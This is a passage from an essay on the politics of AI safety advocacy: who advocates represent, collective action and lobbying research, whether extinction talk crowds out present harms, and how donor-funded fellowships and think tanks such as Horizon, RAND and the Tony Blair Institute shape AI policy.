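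Müller and Spielkamp also describe an "illusion of neutrality". Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so an advocate who speaks for humanity's survival appears to take no side. But putting that risk first pushes aside harms that are harder to count, such as human rights violations, and avoids democratic argument about what to give up. They add that this priority may not even protect humanity's survival. Rights violations could weaken democracy, weaker democracies could cooperate less, and the world might then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this route to catastrophe is about as plausible as one in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals, yet it gets far less attention.

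This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that all other objections must wait because humanity is at stake. It applies less well to the superintelligence statement, whose signatories need not accept any calculation about future generations. FLI's press release also mentions lost jobs and civil liberties. Müller and Spielkamp argue that a focus on long-term risks suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits, but a ban on superintelligence would threaten several companies' plans. AlgorithmWatch also speaks for "affected communities" that never elected it, so it has to answer the same five questions.

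### Why unelected advocates deserve a hearing

A rule that nobody may speak for others without permission would have silenced most reformers. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against slavery in Britain. A few people started it, including former slaves, members of parliament, lawyers and religious leaders. A committee for abolishing the slave trade formed in 1787, Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, and full abolition took about three decades more. Enslaved people could not vote for the campaigners, but nobody could seriously doubt that they wanted to be free, so by the test of considered views the campaigners represented them far better than Parliament did.

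Other confident minorities were wrong. In the early twentieth century, campaigners for eugenics claimed to act for future generations. They helped persuade about thirty American states to allow compulsory sterilisation, and few people at the time consulted the patients. One minority's record can't show whether the next is right, but both examples show the value of hearing from the people concerned before acting in their name.

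Advocacy is also an ordinary part of democracy. Legislators learn about many problems only because somebody cares enough to complain, and small groups with a lot at stake usually organise more easily than a large public. If advocates without a public mandate kept quiet, companies would still lobby and developers would still choose what to train and release, although they have no public mandate either. The lack of a mandate is therefore a reason not to let advocates decide, but a poor reason to ignore them. Without one, a campaigner can honestly say that they believe superintelligence would be a disaster, but not that humanity agrees.

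### Whether to build a mass movement

Some AI safety advocates want a popular movement behind them to give legislators an electoral reason to act. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that deliberately building one would do more harm than good. He argues that most people who favour AI regulation do not share the safety advocates' complicated views about losing control of AI. To recruit them, organisers would have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those concerns could easily take over the movement.

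Its demands would also go out of date. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. Supporters often treat a change of demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

Leicht argues that a legislator who hears from 5,000 worried voters treats them as a sign that many others feel the same way, even if she does not need those 5,000 votes. If funders turn out to have recruited and placed the voters, they are no longer a reliable sign, and opponents can dismiss genuine concern along with manufactured concern. This is a practical case of the problem in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, since a constituency that its own representatives assembled is weak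 evidence of what anyone else wants. Leicht also fears that the movement's wilder protests would discredit researchers and negotiators whom the public cannot tell apart from the protesters.

John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, replied angrily in the comments on Leicht's essay. He asked how anyone dared to suggest that he should not rally his neighbours, and wrote that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who learns of a danger to everybody's children. Leicht answered that democratic engagement is clearly important and that he opposed only incubating it as a strategy. He added that if the public already cares as much as Sherman believes, nobody needs to build a movement.

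Sherman is right about the principle, and Leicht accepts it. Their remaining disagreement depends on telling genuine concern from manufactured concern, which is hard to do. The abolitionists of 1787 had a committee, a strategy and money, but nobody now calls the feeling they stirred up fake. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that technical and policy experts often underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects. Another commenter on Leicht's essay doubted that changing demands weaken a movement, since much of the coalition that won the Brexit referendum later reassembled around new demands. The commenter thought this made bad policy more likely, which supports Leicht's conclusion for a different reason.

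Leicht recommends many narrow groups rather than one broad movement, each representing people with their own stake, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, which speaks for young people and has campaigned against AI-generated sexual images of children. Such groups would probably do better on authorisation and fit, because their members care about what the group asks for. But he also sees an advantage in outsiders not identifying them primarily with AI safety. If safety funders supported these groups, keeping that advantage would mean less disclosure, and the charge of manufactured support would return and be more damaging once somebody found out. Encode avoids much of this risk by naming many of its funders on its website.

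## What a single-issue focus gains and leaves out

Leicht recommends narrow groups that would each press one concern on legislators. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why even a very small group can outweigh a large public this way.

### Five firms against 100 million people

Suppose a proposed rule on testing AI products would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, a net gain of $1 billion for the country. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign for or against the rule would shift its chance of passing by 10 percentage points.

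| Who pays for a campaign | Cost to the payer | Expected gain to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, for the whole campaign against | $10 million | $20 million |
| Each of the five firms, sharing the bill | $2 million | $20 million |
| One citizen, for the whole campaign in favour | $10 million | $2 |
| Each of 100 million citizens, sharing the bill | 10 cents | $2 |

Any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for everything itself. The citizens would gain far more than they paid under the bargain in the last row, but none of them can achieve it alone. One person's 10 cents raises the chance of success by one in a billion, which is worth two millionths of a cent to that person. If the campaign succeeds, everyone receives the $20 whether or not they paid, so each person does best by leaving the campaign to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The firms face it too,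 since each would like the other four to pay, but five firms can easily see who has not contributed.

Olson accepted that large groups can form if they offer members something outsiders cannot get, such as cheap insurance, or if they can compel people to join. The political scientist David Truman had been more hopeful, because he thought officials would respect even unorganised interests for fear that people would organise if officials trampled on them. Gilens and Page point out in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that Olson's logic weakens this protection, because officials who understand it may feel free to ignore much of the population.

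### Who pays for a cause that benefits everyone

If somebody prevents an AI catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who never donated. Olson's logic therefore seems to imply that AI safety groups would barely exist.

Part of the explanation is moral commitment. Some people contribute because they think it right, without calculating what they will get in return, and a cause needs few of them. If one in 10,000 of the 100 million citizens gave $100, the campaign would have $1 million. Wealthy patrons matter more. A donor who cares enough to pay for a whole campaign can't rely on others to fund it. Jack Walker's survey of American interest groups, published in 1983, found that most citizen groups had needed outside money to get started. Professional staff then keep the work going when volunteers tire of it, but their salaries make patrons even more important.

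Dependence on patrons raises a question of accountability that Olson's five firms do not. A group loses $100 when a member who disagrees with it leaves, but it may have to close when a patron does. Its staff therefore have much more reason to listen to the patron than to the public they hope to benefit. A company's lobbyists depend on their employer just as heavily, but legislators know what the employer wants. Patrons also influence which shared goods have an advocate. Several organisations will probably work on a danger that worries a few billionaires, but possibly none on one that worries only poor people.

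### When a minority cares more

Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether a minority that cares greatly should prevail over a majority that cares little. Under majority rule, the majority wins even if its members barely care about the outcome. Dahl took this objection seriously but doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably identify the cases in which the minority ought to win, partly because nobody can directly observe how strongly another person feels.

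In the testing rule example, the intense minority should lose, at least if dollars are a fair measure, because the firms' losses are half the public's gains. But suppose the same $2 billion benefit required one million translators to lose $3,000 each. Their losses would total $3 billion, and they would have the better case. A legislator who judged by how loudly each side complained could not tell the two situations apart.

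With AI, how much people care also depends on what they believe. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a campaigner has no more to lose than her neighbour. She cares more because she puts the risk at 20% and her neighbour puts it near zero. Strong feeling is a good reason to ask people what they know, but giving the campaigner extra weight for caring more would mean accepting her estimate, which is in dispute. The same problem arises with an investor who is passionately sure that AI will cure cancer.

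How strongly people feel already counts in politics, because those who care will spend time and money on lobbying. Unfortunately, this also favors people who have more time and money. One version of quadratic voting, a method that the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, tries to remove that advantage by giving everybody an equal budget of credits. One vote on a question takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100, so people can concentrate their votes on what matters to them, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. Wealth then stops counting, but the campaigner's extra votes would still reflect her estimate of the risk.

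### What studies of American lobbying found

Olson's logic concerns who will organise, but it doesn't settle whether the richer side then wins. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) found that winning depends mostly on factors other than resources. They studied 98 issues, which they picked at random and followed for four years, as Leech and Pfaff note. About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

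The richer side won only about half the time. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together. When telephone companies wanted to abolish a tax on calls, they paid for the entire campaign but recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make it more sympathetic. A strong push for change also tends to provoke strong opposition. Defending existing policy was the most dependable advantage, and support from the president helped either side a great deal.

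These results fit Olson's logic better than they seem to. The sample contained only issues on which somebody was already lobbying, so it left out people who never organised. Existing policy may also reflect the lobbying of earlier years. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves argue that the lobbying community so strongly reflects elite interests that its efforts will not change the balance of power. The advantage of existing policy matters for AI because a group that wants a new limit on developers has to change the law, while a developer that opposes the limit only has to block it.

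Gilens and Page asked more broadly whose preferences predict what the government does. They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then compared the views of people with median incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income (about $146,000 per household in 2012 dollars) and organised interest groups. Each group's views predicted policy fairly well on their own. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the estimated influence of median citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the figure for the affluent was 0.76 and for interest groups 0.56. In this model, support from median citizens made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted, but the chance of adoption rose from 18% when one in five affluent people supported it to 45% when four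 in five did.

Mass-membership groups did little to make up for this. Their positions correlated with the preferences of median citizens at only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Business groups scored −0.10, slightly the other way. Labour unions and the AARP, which represents older Americans, often wanted what average citizens wanted, while gun owners' groups tended to want the opposite. Gilens and Page also found that one mass-membership group had about as much influence as one business group. Business groups had more influence overall because roughly twice as many of them took part in each issue.

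The claim that average citizens have almost no influence has drawn serious criticism. Median and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which median citizens had a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method still estimated that they had almost none. He also found that in the real data, when the two groups disagreed, median citizens got their way about as often as the affluent. The model explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page published a reply.

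An earlier analysis by Gilens looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, Peter Enns argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which part of the data shows a different pattern from the whole. In an example adapted from one of Gelman's readers, officials give the poor and the rich equal weight, so a policy's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support.

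| Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, the poor clearly have influence. In the two middle rows, where the groups disagree, support among the poor rises from 30% to 70% but the chance of passing stays at 50%, so the poor appear to have no influence. Judged by these two rows alone, the rich also appear to have none.

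Enns concludes that policy does respond to the general public. Gelman accepted much of the statistical argument but still thought the rich have more influence than others, and both agreed that data on the 90th income percentile cannot measure the power of the very rich. The estimate of near-zero influence for average citizens therefore looks too low. Neither Bashir's criticism nor Enns's gives much reason to doubt the weak match between organised groups and public opinion. If that match is as weak for AI as it was between 1981 and 2002, a legislature that listens only to organised advocates will get a poor idea of what the public wants.

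### The cost of counting one outcome

A single aim lets staff spend years getting to know one subject well and keep working on it after the newspapers lose interest. This is valuable because most of the issues in Baumgartner's study attracted lobbying for at least six years.

A single-issue focus becomes a problem when a policy affects several things at once. Suppose a legislature faces a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe and is considering three policies.

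| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Medical gains | Control of frontier AI | Other new products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 2% | On time | Several firms | On time |
| Shared safety tests | 1.5% | On time | Several firms | Two months late |
| A licence for two firms only | 1% | Late | Two firms | Late |

A group that counts only the risk of catastrophe always chooses the two-firm licence, whether the medical delay is a month or twenty years.

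A body responsible for every column has to compare them. The licence reduces risk by half a percentage point more than shared tests do. If *C* is the loss in a catastrophe and *K* is the total harm from the delays and concentrated control, the licence is better only when 0.005*C* is greater than *K*, meaning the catastrophe must be more than 200 times as bad as those harms.

Suppose the delayed treatments would save 6 million lives a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and the licence has no other drawbacks. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.1 billion people alive, the extra half-point reduction in risk saves 40.5 million lives on average, which is worth a delay of almost seven years. If it would kill 100 million people, the same reduction saves 500,000 lives on average, which is worth a delay of one month. The safety group may well be right to want the licence, but it would want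 it in both cases.

Concentrated control is harder to evaluate. In the unilateralist's curse calculation, reducing the number of independent developers from five to two lowers the chance that at least one of them takes a bad step from 57.8% to 29.2%, so a safety group might even count concentration as a benefit. A legislature would also have to ask what two firms could do with so much power, and whether anyone could later take it away. It would know much more about this drawback than about the risk, because the licence would certainly leave two firms in charge, while a half-point difference between two policies could easily be an error. The two camps in Rosenberg and Karger's study were almost 20 percentage points apart.

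A group that counts only innovation, meaning how soon new products arrive, always chooses no new rule. It would refuse shared tests even if they delayed only products that cure nobody, and only by two months. It would do so although the tests would remove half a percentage point of risk, which is again worth 40.5 million lives if the catastrophe is extinction. If the legislature insisted on some rule, the group would back shared tests over the licence and might look moderate, though it had not considered the risk.

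Single-issue groups can reply that weighing the outcomes is the legislature's job, much as a defence lawyer leaves the verdict to the judge. That is fair when every outcome has an advocate of similar strength. But in this example, the two firms that expect to receive the licence have far more reason to organise than patients who do not yet know they will need a treatment.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

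Other critics share Müller and Spielkamp's worry that a focus on extinction pushes other harms aside, which would do damage even before any policy reaches a vote. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about lost jobs, biased software and corporate accountability into puzzles about controlling a machine that does not yet exist, while warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm get little help. Critics were already making this argument in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that advice and disputes it.

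O'Sullivan's evidence comes from governments and funders. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce that concentrated on extreme risks. Philanthropists close to effective altruism put a good deal of money into AI safety research, and young researchers tend to choose work that has funding. These examples show that future dangers have received official attention, but not that present harms would otherwise have received more. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

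Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the charge that concerns ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey company Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments,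 how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

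In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would succeed by luck. After that correction, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such fall. A small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one seems unlikely among people who read a few headlines.

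Evidence from campaigners also gives some reason to doubt that the public is easily distracted. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think campaigns centred on extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. They work in advocacy and communications, so they are hardly neutral, but if they are right, even a group that cares only about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms.

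This may not hold in a legislature. A survey participant can rate two dangers 9 out of 10 each, but a committee has to divide limited time between them. Suppose it holds ten days of hearings on AI a year and used to spend eight of them on present harms. If it now gives six days to catastrophic risk, present harms lose half their time, even if every member worries about them as much as before. But fear of catastrophe might also persuade the committee to hold twenty days of hearings, which could give present harms more time. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

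*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same line between individuals and institutions, and treats the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. To answer them, researchers would need records of hearings, bills, grants and appointments from before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023. They would still have to separate the effect of the focus on extinction from that of ChatGPT, which appeared a few months earlier and drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once.

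## Influence through funded staff and think tanks

Legislative committee staff suggest subjects and witnesses for hearings, so they help determine how a committee divides its hearings between catastrophic risk and present harms. Few of them have technical training. A donor who pays for technically trained staff can influence which problems and options legislators consider without meeting a legislator. Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda-setting.

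### From a donation to a desk in Congress

The usual route has five steps:

1. A donor gives money to an institute that runs a fellowship.
2. The institute selects and trains people with useful skills.
3. A senator, committee or agency that lacks such people takes one on, while the institute pays the salary.
4. The fellow briefs the office, helps to draft bills and suggests whom to consult.
5. When the fellowship ends, the office may hire the fellow.

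In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies.

The donor can have influence without giving anyone orders. If a fellowship mostly attracts people who already fear an AI catastrophe, their offices will hear more about catastrophe even if every fellow is honest and independent. In a 2017 talk, Jason Matheny recommended government jobs to effective altruists. He worked at a US intelligence research agency at the time and now runs the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* quotes him saying that even "fairly junior positions" can "wield incredible influence".

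### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Politico drew wide attention to this route in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The network's main donor was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

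By the time of the article, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for companies working on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments, on two congressional committees that handle AI bills, and at think tanks.

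Critics alleged a conflict of interest because the donors had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest.

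Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that it took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI paid for safety work and bought no shares. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the fellowship welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

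Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

The investigation established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote against an office's wishes, or any senator who changed position because of a fellow. Congress never passed the licensing plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", so supporters of licensing were probably not acting for Anthropic.

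Horizon has grown since then. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (late 2025) reports that Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna also run, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One was placed with Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy the most advanced chips before foreign customers. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and the fear of an AI apocalypse, which suggests that Horizon does not enforce a single view.

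### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, which also lent staff, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million the next month for biosecurity. That April, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several people a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the proposal was unfinished, and said that funders could not influence RAND's conclusions.

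President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. In a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023.

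RAND's spokesman told Fox News that Matheny had no role in writing the order, but RAND researchers gave technical advice when policymakers asked for it. In October 2023, Matheny had told a staff meeting that RAND's work had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner.

This is much better evidence of influence than a list of the offices where fellows worked, because it connects an organisation's advice to the text of a decision. It does not show what the White House would have done without RAND. The overlap between the order and the testimony is weak evidence by itself, because both may reflect ideas already in circulation, or the testimony may reflect work on the order. If the White House asked RAND for help because it had already decided to regulate these models, RAND may have changed the wording more than the policy. The order also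 omitted a central part of Alstott's April proposal, a general licensing requirement.

Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $10.5 million, in the month Biden signed the order (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). It added $2.5 million in 2024, partly for a training programme in technology policy, and gave another $6 million for RAND's technology and security centre. With the two grants from the spring of 2023, the total is $34.5 million. A grant made after RAND had given its advice cannot have paid for that advice, though the hope of further grants might encourage an institute to keep its donor happy.

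The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

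Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep. He says that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He probably influenced the policy, as senior advisers are supposed to. But many people concerned with national security wanted the same limits for military reasons, so the White House might well have adopted them without him.

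### Britain's AI taskforce

Britain set up its AI taskforce in April 2023. When the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth arrived to chair it in June, the department responsible had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who worked on frontier AI. In its first report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had "materially influenced" much of Britain's investment in AI safety. He had paused his doctorate in April to take the job. This supports Matheny's view of junior posts, but the minister had recruited Rajkumar and the department employed him.

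The UK government gave Hogarth's taskforce delegated authority so that it could make decisions quickly. The taskforce began with an advisory board of seven, including three national security officials, a doctor and two AI researchers. It also worked with outside organisations such as RAND and the Center for AI Safety, both of which had received Open Philanthropy grants. Hogarth put the number of partners at 11 in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

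Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) objected to several of these people. Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers on the board, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI the $30 million. David Krueger, who helped plan the taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. The department did not answer the reporters' question about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The taskforce had said its appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest rules.

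The timing suggests that these advisers did not turn the government towards extreme risks on their own. The taskforce announced its board in September, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already raised those risks in May, when he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked about a public declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which had Open Philanthropy money, organised the declaration and so helped bring the subject to him through public argument. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also briefed him directly that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to the New Statesman (2026).

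The British government asked the companies for their models' weights, which they regarded as their most valuable property, and gave up only when they refused, so it was not simply serving them. Officials concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies or risk losing all access to the models. The companies' control over access limited what Sunak's government could do, regardless of who advised him.

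### Policy after the order's revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed, so whatever influence RAND had on it did not last. But in May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that his administration was considering oversight of advanced models because Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. The administration had campaigned against the "doomers", so it was unlikely to be following RAND's advice out of loyalty. Officials who had rejected oversight seem to have reconsidered it because of a dangerous capability, which weakens the claim that earlier governments adopted it only because of funded advisers.

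Trump's later withdrawal of a new AI order is a clearer example of access followed by a changed decision. He had invited executives to the Oval Office and was about to announce the order, but withdrew it within hours of calls with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who each spoke to him between a Wednesday night and the Thursday morning. Tech Policy Press adds that Trump called the order a "blocker", although the leaked draft did not fully support that description. He may have had other reasons for withdrawing it, but nothing reporters have published about Horizon comes as close to showing that someone changed a decision.

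Industry also has far more lobbyists and money than the fellowships. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times Horizon's first grant. But that money covered every subject the companies cared about, and fellows already work in the office where lobbyists have to ask for a meeting. A small programme could therefore have more influence than its budget suggests, especially where nobody else in the office understands the subject.

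### The same route with other donors' money

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did this earlier through his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, which indirectly paid several staff of the White House science office, including a man who later became the office's chief of staff. Winters (2022) points out in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies while helping to shape AI policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

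In the largest example, Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, gave Britain's Tony Blair Institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged another $218 million, according to Lighthouse Reports (2025). The $348 million total is slightly more than the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risks worldwide by October 2023. The institute had a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023, while the New Statesman puts the income of well-known British think tanks such as Policy Exchange at £4.3 million. The comparison is imperfect because the institute works in at least 45 countries and on issues other than AI.

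The Tony Blair Institute paid for its adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months from November 2024 in the British technology department, advising on how to carry out the government's AI plan, according to openDemocracy (2026). It also hired a senior civil servant who had led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to their old job. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* calls this a possible loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

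Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, so Ellison's business interest is more direct than Moskovitz's. In February 2025 Ellison called British health data "fragmented". Two weeks later, the institute used the same word about the country's data in a report calling for a national data library. Former employees told Lighthouse Reports that they had promoted Oracle's products to governments even when they thought other choices would be better, but most of the 29 current and former staff interviewed spoke anonymously. Labour had also put the data library in its manifesto before the report came out, and reporters have not shown that ministers would have dropped the idea without the institute.

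Technology investors with a different agenda have used the same methods. The Daily Herald reports that a supper club led by Jacob Helberg, which later received money from the investor Peter Thiel's venture firm, helped draft the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The club then began preparing an executive order. Helping to draft a law that passed is stronger evidence of influence than placing a fellow, though many legislators already wanted to act against TikTok.

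| Organisation | Donor's business interest | Access | Strongest evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | Staff in Congress and agencies | Fellows worked on related policy |
| RAND | The same, through Open Philanthropy | Advice to the White House | Reported drafts for an order Biden signed |
| Schmidt Futures | Schmidt's AI investments | Staff in the White House science office | Staff held senior posts |
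| Tony Blair Institute | Oracle's public contracts | Staff in the department, meetings with ministers | Advice on carrying out the AI plan |
| Helberg's group | Thiel's technology investments | Work with legislators | Helped draft a law that passed |

AlgorithmWatch (2025) argues that longtermists and effective altruists receive outsized resources, and they do have far more money than most civil rights groups. But Ellison's gifts show that donors with no known interest in human extinction can spend just as much. A rule aimed only at effective altruists would not cover the largest donor in the table.

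### Pressure on donors and their grantees

In September 2024 Cruz asked RAND to describe its part in Biden's order, name the staff involved and list its government grants on AI and misinformation, all within two weeks. He was then the committee's senior Republican, in the minority, and his letter did not have the force of a subpoena. Some of his questions were reasonable, but he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. It had given money to OpenAI, and the fortune behind it came from Facebook.

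In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, the company's lawyers subpoenaed Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised the plan. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, denied that Musk funded the group and complained that OpenAI had also asked for private messages about a Californian AI safety bill. The public has good reason to know who pays for advocacy, but a small group may spend much of its budget answering a large company's lawyers. A disclosure law that applied to every group would give the public more information without letting one side choose whom to question.

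Donors have responded to criticism too. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but until the charity sells the shares, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### What disclosure leaves out

Open Philanthropy publishes the size and general purpose of many grants, which is more than some of its rivals and allies do. Horizon names its fellows, their hosts and often their previous jobs. But several of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were for Matheny to spend at his discretion, so the public record shows only roughly what they funded.

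Other donors are harder to trace, and legislators cannot take account of a donor's interests without knowing who the donor is. Horizon has received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which lets rich people give without attaching their names to each grant. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. By contrast, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was funding another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, entirely by himself.

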